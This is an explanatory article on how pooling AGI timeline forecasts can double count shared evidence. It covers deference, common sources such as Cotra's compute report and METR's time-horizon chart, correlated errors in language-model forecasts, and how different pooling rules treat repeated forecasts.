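# Double counting of shared evidence when pooling AGI timeline forecasts

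## Pooling AGI forecasts and counting the same evidence twice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so a careful forecaster gives probabilities instead of a date, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one. The forecaster's *arrival distribution* gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each future year. On a graph, it is a curve that never falls, because AGI that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

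Hardly anyone draws such a curve directly. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a continuous distribution to each person's three points and combines the fitted curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. The combined curve is called a *pool*, and so is the rule for making it.

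*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) already surveyed a large literature on pooling. Forecasters know different things and make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts should bring together what they know and cancel some of their mistakes. Another reason to pool AGI forecasts is that no single group has shown itself reliable enough to be trusted alone. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours comparison of forecasts made between 2022 and early 2025, concludes that none of them looks especially reliable.

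The forecasts come from four kinds of sources. Researcher surveys reach the most people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from volunteers, whose combined forecasts have a good record on near-term political and economic questions. Explicit models state how AGI would come about and turn estimates of the inputs into a probability distribution over arrival dates. People inside AI laboratories, especially company heads, also make public predictions. They see the next systems before anyone else does, but they also have products to sell and money to raise.

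These kinds overlap. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong records, and one of them could also answer Grace's survey and predict on Metaculus.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, pooled AGI timeline forecasts in a January 2023 review. Its staff weighted five explicit models and five judgement-based forecasts, and combined each set separately. The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. Epoch AI warned that the people behind the judgements may have used the models as inputs. If the staff had merged all ten forecasts, each model could have been counted once directly and again through the judgements of people who had read it.

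### Two friends and one weather bulletin

*Double counting* is the mistake of treating evidence that several forecasts share as if each forecast had supplied it independently.

Based on the season, Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. A friend tells her to expect rain, and later a second friend tells her the same. Both are repeating the same weather bulletin. Suppose the bulletin forecasts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days.

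The calculation is easiest in *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance of rain is odds of 0.25. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if it is going to rain, divided by the probability of seeing it if it is not. The bulletin forecasts rain before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, so the ratio here is 80/20, or 4. The first friend's report takes Anna's odds from 0.25 to 1, which is a 50% chance. If she treats the second report as new evidence, she multiplies by 4 again and reaches odds of 4, or 80%. But the second friend read the same bulletin, so the second report adds no information and the right answer is still 50%. With ten friends who had all read that bulletin, the same mistake would take her to odds of about 262,000 to 1.

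Forecasters often work with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because it turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, 50% is zero, 20% is −1.39 and 80% is +1.39, so each report that Anna counts adds 1.39. Double counting means adding the same number twice. The scale also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can represent a lot of evidence. The step from 99% to 99.9% is as long as the step from 50% to about 91%.

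Real forecasters seldom only repeat shared evidence. A friend who reads the bulletin and also looks at the sky gives Anna some new evidence, but less than a full second factor of 4. Most AGI forecasts are probably also partly independent.

### Agreement that comes from the truth

Agreement among forecasters is not in itself a bad sign. Suppose the first friend read the bulletin while the second looked at a barometer. Over a year their reports would still tend to match, because the bulletin and the barometer both respond to the weather. Anna can safely count both reports because they come from different sources.

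What she needs is *conditional independence*: given the true answer, knowing one forecast tells nothing further about another. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the truth and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the forecasts,

$$P(x_2 \mid x_1, \theta) = P(x_2 \mid \theta).$$

Anna does not know $\theta$, so hearing the first friend changes what she expects from the second. But someone who already knew it would rain could learn nothing about the barometer from the bulletin. If the barometer is as good as the bulletin, Anna's 80% is now correct.

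The same holds for forecasts of a quantity such as a date. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), a theoretical paper on experts who see one another's forecasts, defines an expert's error as the forecast minus the truth, $\varepsilon_i = x_i - \theta$, and locates the dependence between experts in how those errors move together. Take two forecasters who answer many questions. Let the true answers vary with variance $\tau^2$, let each forecaster's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and be unrelated to the truth, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. Then

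$$\text{correlation of the forecasts} = \frac{\tau^2 + \rho\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The correlation is still above zero when $\rho = 0$. If the truth varies three times as widely as the errors do ($\tau = 3\sigma$), two forecasters who have never shared a source correlate at 0.9 because both track the truth. Only the term with $\rho$ does harm. It comes from *common error*, the part of the error that is the same in every forecast and does not average away. If one misleading report has pulled ten forecasters ten years too early, averaging their forecasts will reduce their individual errors, but the shared ten-year error will remain.

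AGI will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet, so we have no past answers to help us separate the two sources of agreement among forecasters. A cluster of medians around one date could mean that the forecasters copied each other or that they are all roughly right, and we can't tell which from the cluster alone.

Errors in forecast arrival dates are often measured in the logarithm of the years remaining, because forecasts can be very lopsided in plain years. In October 2022, the Metaculus forecast tabulated by Epoch AI gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025, 50% by 2039 and 90% by 2193. These dates are 3, 17 and 171 years from 2022, so the upper point is 154 years from the median and the lower point is only 14. The ratios are much closer, with the upper point about 10 times the median and the median a little under 6 times the lower point. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast of 10 years when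 the truth is 20 has the same size of error as a forecast of 40, which fits most people's sense of how wrong each is.

The logarithmic scale is convenient but does not suit every forecast. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, gave a forecast with 10%, 50% and 90% points at 2024, 2043 and 2104, and taking logarithms skews it in the opposite direction. The scale also cannot represent the possibility that AGI never arrives, so an analyst has to handle that separately.

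### Where common error comes from

Forecasts can come to share errors in four ways, which leave different traces.

The most obvious way forecasts share evidence is by relying on the same data. If two people study the same chart of AI progress and it is misleading, both will be misled. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), a statistical paper on combining probabilities, explains that when experts share some of their information, their reports contain less that is new, so whoever combines them has less reason to move away from the starting probability. Forecasters also react to the same news. Between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys, the median date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and 80,000 Hours interprets the change as surprise at ChatGPT and the language models behind it. Other forecasters shortened their estimates in the same period.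 ChatGPT was real evidence and they were right to react to it, but they were all reacting to the same event.

*Deference* means adopting or moving towards another person's forecast because it is theirs, without judging the evidence oneself. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were updating on one another's views as if these were independent, when all their information came from the same ten or so people. Evan Gaensbauer, replying to Clarke, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon cross some threshold of ability. They were relying on smart people they trusted, and when he asked a couple of those people, he traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so the deference did no harm in that case, but anyone who had treated the dozen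 reports as independent would have counted one source a dozen times.

Nobody has measured well how common this is. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked users of two online forums where AI timelines are a regular topic to name the people they deferred to most. Among the 91 who answered, the most frequent replies were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a prominent explicit model. Each was given at least twice as often as any other reply. The respondents were self-selected, and Clarke concedes that the line between deferring and thinking for oneself is vague. One reason, which a commenter on the earlier post had explained, is that someone who hears "AI is N years away" together with technical arguments may believe the arguments persuaded them when the speaker's standing did.

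Deference can even make independent forecasts dependent. Suppose two equally accurate experts with independent errors show each other their forecasts, and each sensibly reports the average. Both now report the same number, which has half the error variance of either original forecast. A listener who treats the two reports as independent will mistakenly halve the variance again.

*The same modelling assumption or prior* can correlate the forecasts of people who have neither read the same data nor listened to each other. One team might study the brain and another the price of chips, but if both wrongly assume that AGI comes once affordable computing power passes some threshold, their forecasts will err in the same direction. Similarly, forecasters who share a prior based on the number of years AI research has gone without success since 1956 will make similar forecasts whatever else they know.

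The last origin is *the same selection of who gets asked*, which can be invisible in any one person's reasoning. A commenter under Clarke's post gave an example from philosophy, where 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Asking another hundred philosophers of religion would not bring the figure down. In AGI forecasting, 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found those in academia more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the frontier laboratories. Interviews at the laboratories alone would have shown more agreement because they would have missed the academics' scepticism.

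Survey bias can make forecasts too late as well as too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey gives some evidence of a bias in the other direction. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023, and 15% answered. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level machines earlier. This difference alone would make the published dates a little too late. Contacting more people would not have corrected it, because the difference in response rates would have remained.

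### Forecasts that answer different questions

Forecasters also define AGI differently, which is a separate problem from correlated errors. Forecasters who use different definitions are answering different questions, so there is no single correct answer against which to measure their errors. The Metaculus question sets four conditions, including robotic manipulation. Samotsvety's forecasters predicted when a machine could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with experts on call. In such a test, a skilled judge tries to expose the machine through conversation. Epoch AI pooled forecasts that used such different definitions, but advised readers to take the result with extra caution.

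If everything that meets one definition of AGI also meets a looser one, the probability of arrival by any given year can't be higher under the stricter definition, whatever the evidence. Two coherent forecasters who give the same median under two such definitions therefore disagree. Forecasters can also rely on exactly the same evidence and publish dates twenty years apart because their definitions differ. Anyone who judges independence by the spread of the dates will mistake their forecasts for independent ones.

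Differences in wording can produce similar gaps even when the meaning doesn't clearly differ. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at all *tasks* by 2047. According to 80,000 Hours' review, they gave only a 20% chance that all *occupations* would be automated by 2079. The review's author could not see why the answers differed so much, since occupations are bundles of tasks. Perhaps respondents were thinking of jobs that people might keep even if machines could do them, such as being a priest. Or perhaps they had not thought hard about either question. Anyone pooling forecasts has to choose one question before assessing how much the forecasts depend on each other.

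### Two kinds of harm

Once the question is fixed, double counting can distort a pool in two ways. One is *excess confidence*, as when Anna says 80% but her evidence supports only 50%. In a forecast of arrival dates, the curve then rises too steeply around its median and leaves too little probability for much earlier or much later dates. Clarke had a related form in mind, in which timelines become too resilient because people who think they have more evidence than they do update too little when new evidence comes in.

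The other is *excess weight on the most repeated view*. Suppose five forecasters take their median of 2035 from one report and a sixth, working alone, says 2065. The plain average is 2040. If the five added nothing of their own, and the report and the sixth forecaster deserve equal trust, the average should be 2050, so counting the report five times makes the result ten years too early.

Either harm can occur without the other. If the sixth forecaster had also said 2035, the repetition would not have moved the average, and the only danger would have been mistaking six matching answers for six pieces of evidence.

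## Which sources AGI forecasts have in common

Pooling forecasts can double count a report only if at least two of them rely on it. Some forecasters publish their data and name the people they listen to, so readers can trace which sources they share. Most give a number without reasons, so readers can only guess that they share a source, though sometimes the guess is very plausible.

### What the current forecasts rest on

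According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts collected the newest answers to Grace's researcher survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It invited authors at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team screened out people who should not have received the invitation. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas respondents in the 2016 round gave 2061. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

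The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI as an AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date is 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is a 40% chance by 2050, which suggests that the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050, though the calculation is rough because both figures are medians.

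The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts when AI will reach a milestone short of AGI called the *Automated Coder*. An AI reaches it when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They wrote that their best single piece of evidence was a chart of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and clarified that these dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, a third author, gave a 60% chance by January 2030.

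TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects statements by laboratory heads from early 2026, but it misreports the median of AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047. Such mistakes are a small source of shared error, because anyone who pools press summaries copies them. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of "substantial errors" in news articles about its own dates.

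| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Respondents' own judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Panellists' own judgement |
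| Metaculus | 26 July 2026 | First general AI system, with four conditions including robotic manipulation | Median October 2032 | Each forecaster's own choice |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | METR's series, usefulness of coding agents, company revenue, predictions by company researchers |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder, with progress as fast as is feasible | Slightly earlier; Halstead 60% by January 2030 | Speed-up of programmers, company revenue, METR's series |
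| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI, undefined | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | Coding automation, AI speeding up AI research |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI, undefined | About 50% by 2030 | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI, undefined | By the end of 2026, if xAI's infrastructure grows as planned | None |

The Metaculus date comes from the platform's list of AGI questions, where about 1,900 people had made forecasts. Only the AI Futures Project identifies its evidence precisely enough to trace.

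### Cotra's compute-anchor report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is an example of a single source that could influence many forecasts. It uses a *compute-anchor model*, which predicts when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computing power it requires and when that much will be affordable. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. She based this estimate largely on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make that much computation affordable.

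Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 review, describes Cotra's model and one by Epoch AI as influential. Both assume the scaling hypothesis, roughly that AI trained with more computing power and data will keep becoming more capable. The review finds the same assumption behind many other forecasts, perhaps including some by people who have never read Cotra's report.

Some of the links to Cotra's report are documented, starting with her own forecast. According to Convergence Analysis, her personal estimates in 2020 closely matched her model, so pooling the two would have counted nearly the same estimate twice. By 2022 she had moved well away from the model, to a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, so "deferring to Cotra" could then mean using either of two quite different dates.

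Forecasters could also adopt Cotra's framework without adopting her dates. Clarke's 2022 post on deference gives sample answers for people who want to be open about their sources. In one, an imagined forecaster puts their own numbers into Cotra's framework, reflects for half an hour and gets a median of 2030. This person would appear to disagree with Cotra, whose dates are later, but both forecasts are based on the assumption that computing power determines when AGI arrives.

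Any estimate of how much the forecasts of 2026 still draw on the report is conjecture. Like the report, the AI Futures Project's model estimates how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a milestone requires and when developers will have it. But it bases that requirement on measurements of current AI, which did not exist in 2020. Forecasters can also read the report without accepting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the risks of AI, knew it well and rejected it.

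### METR's time-horizon series

The document most widely shared today is probably a chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and records their times, then has the AI attempt each task several times. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results,

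$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

Forecasters can get an AGI date by extending the trend in $h$ to a much longer horizon. The first AI Futures Model did this with METR's data, and the April 2026 update put the doubling time at 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), down from 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and derived a median of three years to AGI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months and infers that in 2027 AI could be doing tasks that take a person weeks. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may well have considered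 METR's chart too, but that is conjecture.

*AI 2027* may depend less on METR's first chart than it appears to. It came out in April 2025, a month after the chart, and the timelines forecast published with it discusses how to extend the horizon trend. But one of the scenario's authors later said that they had formed their views and nearly finished writing before the chart came out. Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the scenario's dates followed Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. If so, the chart supported the scenario's dates but did not produce them.

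A mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026 illustrates how one error might spread across forecasts. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths, and its procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only at long task lengths, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at an even longer one. The penalty therefore made the horizons of strong models too long. METR (2026) reported that the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After the fix, Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on that measure, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The horizons of earlier models changed less, so the mistake had exaggerated the speed of progress as well as its current level.

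Suppose the uncorrected data show the horizon rising from 1 hour to 15 hours in a year, but the true final figure is 12. The doubling time then appears to be 3.1 months instead of 3.3. A forecaster who expects AGI at a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, will predict it in 22 months, whereas the corrected data imply 25. Everyone who extrapolates from the uncorrected data in this way will predict a date three months too early.

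However, the fix may not push every forecast in the same direction. The penalty had made 80% horizons too short, especially for earlier models, so removing it lengthened them. Kokotajlo states his requirement for the Automated Coder as an 80% horizon, which he cut in April from three years to one. On that measure, the fix raises the current level, which brings the forecast date closer, but it also makes past growth look slower, which pushes the date back. Forecasters also can't use the 50% and 80% horizons as independent checks on each other. METR (2026) had noted in January that the two are not fully independent estimates, because both come from the same two-parameter curve.

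METR corrected its own chart, but no forecaster is on record as having changed a date because of the fix, and a three-month shift would hardly show in most arrival distributions. The three-year median in *METR Time Horizons* dates from before the fix, so that forecast certainly used the uncorrected series. The AI Futures Project's April update came out a month after the fix and moved its dates earlier. It lists METR's larger task set, newly measured models and a faster doubling time among its reasons, but does not mention the fix or state whether its data came from before or after it. By August the group was relying less on time horizons, but for other reasons, such as not knowing which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder.

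Forecasts that use the series also share its larger uncertainties. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7. Correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower it another 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of this. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

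Even so, an error in the current level has a limited effect on dates if the growth rate is right. If the horizon everyone uses is twice the true one, their forecasts are ahead by one doubling, or about four months at recent speeds. The future trend matters far more. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model by default made each doubling easier than the last. One reader switched this off, so that horizons grew at a steady exponential rate with effective compute. With the same METR data, the model's date for the Automated Coder moved to 2042, more than a decade later than Kokotajlo's median at the time.

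Mistakes in a forecasting model can spread between forecasts just as mistakes in data can. A critic who writes as titotal found errors in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the main correction changed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Any forecast that had copied the model's output would have included the same error. The model's median was December 2028, but Lifland had given 2030 as his own because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found.

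### Forecasters who rely on one another

In its August update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AGI companies. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_1$ the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and $d$ the doubling time, then

$$\text{time to the Automated Coder} = d\,\log_2\frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

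Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the Automated Coder and 5 months for the doubling time, which together give 21 months. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, but he chose a longer one because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have given 15 months, so deference lengthened his estimate by about half a year.

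Kokotajlo's figure for today's uplift draws on an Anthropic staff survey, a METR study and a private estimate by Greenblatt. An analyst who pooled the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three separate opinions would therefore count Greenblatt's judgement twice, once directly and once through Kokotajlo's forecast. Adding Amodei's prediction would probably also double count some of Anthropic's experience, since he too cites progress in automating code. This is an inference, because Amodei may have had other evidence in mind.

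Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from three methods (uplift, revenue and time horizons), and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. RAND's review of AGI forecasting similarly points to agreement between independent methods. Kokotajlo's three methods use different measurements, but they all feed into one simulation of AI progress, and he chose the parameters for each.

The same person can also belong to two groups. 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety as one of its five groups of experts and notes that Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also worked on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project also draws on the views of laboratory staff. In April, company researchers whom its authors respect expected automated AI research sooner than the authors did. The authors counted this as some evidence but gave it little weight, since many other researchers expect it later.

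In an online discussion of AI timelines, Greenblatt put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said he usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid *deference cascades*, in which each person passes on a view taken from someone else. After deferring, his distribution is slightly wider and its median somewhat later. He added that he cannot completely separate his own view from deference, because his views come from talking to many people. For anyone building a pool, the number without deference is more useful, because the pool can include the other people's views directly.

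Clarke complained in 2022 that few people who reported a timeline had worked it out themselves, and fewer still explained whom they had relied on. Evan Gaensbauer replied that he had tried asking and often got no answer. Clarke feared that groups who talked mostly to each other would drift towards similar dates without good reason. His "ten people" example illustrated this suspicion, but he had not traced the views of any particular forecasters.

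Clarke's October 2022 survey is the nearest thing to data. It asked each respondent for a first, second and third choice. "Myself" and Cotra ranked highest, followed by Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. Each of these four received roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked lower. Weighting first, second and third choices at three, two and one points changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

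The survey's organisers also grouped people whose views they thought depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one cluster, named after Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Yudkowsky and MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, formed a second, while Kokotajlo stood alone. The organisers acknowledged that other groupings were possible. If their grouping is right, someone who consulted Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would have heard something closer to one opinion than to three.

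The results could understate deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less often named people themselves deferred to the leading ones, and a commenter noted that respondents might want to appear to have their own views. The results could also overstate deference, because the survey drew on forums where one would expect the most deference to a few well-known people. The survey asked only for a ranking, so someone who takes 90% of a forecast from Cotra and someone who takes 10% could both have put her first. It also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure whom forecasters listen to now.

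Forecasts can depend even on a person the forecasters distrust. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference". For example, if a community dismisses the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, his argument that current methods cannot produce AGI may lead its members to expect AGI sooner. Their forecasts then share him as a source.

### Language models as a common source

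Forecasters can now consult chatbots, and many may be using the same few. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) examined whether the main language models make the same forecasting mistakes and whether human forecasters had picked up those mistakes.

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, where yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models had probably seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the 154 questions most suspected of this. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between pairs of human forecasters in earlier research and concludes that the three models behave almost like a single source.

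The correlation exaggerates how far the models share mistakes, though. Two models that both answered 50% to a series of fair coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors without either making a mistake, because the same unpredictable outcome counts against both. Real questions are less random than coin tosses, and the Metaculus crowd predicted these much better than the models did, but part of the 0.77 must still come from events that nobody could have foreseen. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

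To test whether people had picked up these errors, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers ($r = 0.20$), but models and people should both tend towards the truth as news comes in. After Spiro controlled for that, a crowd that differed from the models by 10 percentage points moved only about 0.2 points towards them, which is indistinguishable from zero.

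So Spiro could not detect any transmission to these skilled forecasters. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of finding an effect of the size observed. It also compared the last crowd forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for two months, so it would have missed any influence that built up later.

The models may have learned this bias from people through their training text, as Spiro suggests. Before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, the same amount as the models did later. After the launch, the crowd's bias on these questions reversed slightly, but this comparison rests on 16 questions from before the launch and 8 from after it.

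None of this measured forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The public writing about AI that chatbots are trained on presumably includes *AI 2027*, Cotra's report and many comments on both. A forecaster who asks a chatbot for a date could get an answer that restates those sources but looks like a new opinion. It is unknown whether this has changed any published AGI forecast.

### Evidence that the forecasts are partly independent

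The dates in the table are far apart, and different definitions can explain only part of the gap. If a single report or chart had determined them all, they should be closer together. Even people who use the same chart can disagree. In April, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who do so, gave medians two years apart for the same milestone.

METR's time-horizon series cannot have shaped the researcher survey's 2042 median, because AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, three months before METR released its first time-horizon data. Some respondents may have read Cotra's report, but there is no record of how many. The respondents write technical papers, and most may never have read a report on AGI timelines.

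Similar dates appeared before either source existed. Convergence Analysis cites a 2012–2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 550 experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, only two years from AI Impacts' latest figure. The match could be chance. The earlier experts were looking 27 years ahead and the later ones 18, and people may tend to place AGI a few decades away whenever they are asked. Convergence Analysis calls this tendency Platt's Law and warns that it could make forecasts look alike without any evidence behind them.

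Forecasters can discuss each other's evidence and still disagree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. One question asked when Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists. In the final round, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that this would happen by 2050, and the median AI expert gave 46%.

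Forecasts that differ this much can still have errors in common, because ten forecasters can disagree by decades and all be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The first three groups made errors in the same direction, but this does not show that they used the same sources, because faster progress than almost anyone expected would have had the same effect on forecasters who shared none.

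## What common pooling rules do with a repeated source

The harm from a repeated source depends on the rule used to combine the forecasts. Suppose several forecasters each give a probability that AGI will arrive by 2035. People usually combine these probabilities in one of four ways.

The *arithmetic mean of probabilities* is the ordinary average. The *median* is the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values if the number of forecasters is even. For the *geometric mean of odds*, an analyst turns each probability into odds, multiplies the $n$ odds together and takes the $n$th root,

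$$o = (o_1 \, o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n},$$

which amounts to averaging the log-odds.

The *product of odds relative to a prior* is what Anna calculated from her friends' weather reports. It assumes that all the forecasters started from the same prior odds $o_0$ and then saw evidence of their own. Forecaster $i$'s evidence must have multiplied the odds by $o_i/o_0$, so the pool applies every forecaster's factor to the prior:

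$$o = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} \times \cdots \times \frac{o_n}{o_0}.$$

This is the right answer if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent.

The two means differ most when somebody gives an extreme answer. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 3.2%. Changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers the arithmetic mean only to 5.05%, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, and a drawback if they were overconfident.

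### Copies of one forecast

Suppose five forecasters all say 70% because they copied the same report. Copying adds no evidence, whether or not the report is right, so the pooled forecast should also be 70%. Both means and the median give that result. The product rule, starting from a 50% prior, multiplies odds of 7/3 together five times and gives about 69 to 1, or 98.6%.

Suppose two forecasters copied a 70% forecast from the same report, while a third worked separately and arrived at 30%. If the report and the third forecaster deserve equal trust, the pooled forecast should be 50%. All four rules give 50% if the analyst notices the copying and enters the report only once. If the analyst enters it twice, both means rise to about 57%, and the product and the median rise to 70%.

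| Forecasts entered | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Product, from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% five times | 70% | 70% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 70% once, 30% once | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% twice, 30% once | 56.7% | 57.0% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% five times, 30% once | 63.3% | 63.8% | 70% | 96.7% |

Pooling with any kind of mean gives a repeated report too much weight. Each extra copy pulls the pooled forecast towards that report but never past it, because a mean always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The same is true of the median. The product has no such limit, and with enough copies it comes arbitrarily close to certainty.

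Copies can still make an average look too confident, though the effect is milder. If the repeated report gives a narrow range of dates and the separate forecaster gives a wide one, counting the report five times makes the pooled curve nearly as narrow as the report's. Averaging does not make the curve any narrower than that, but the report's own range may already be too narrow.

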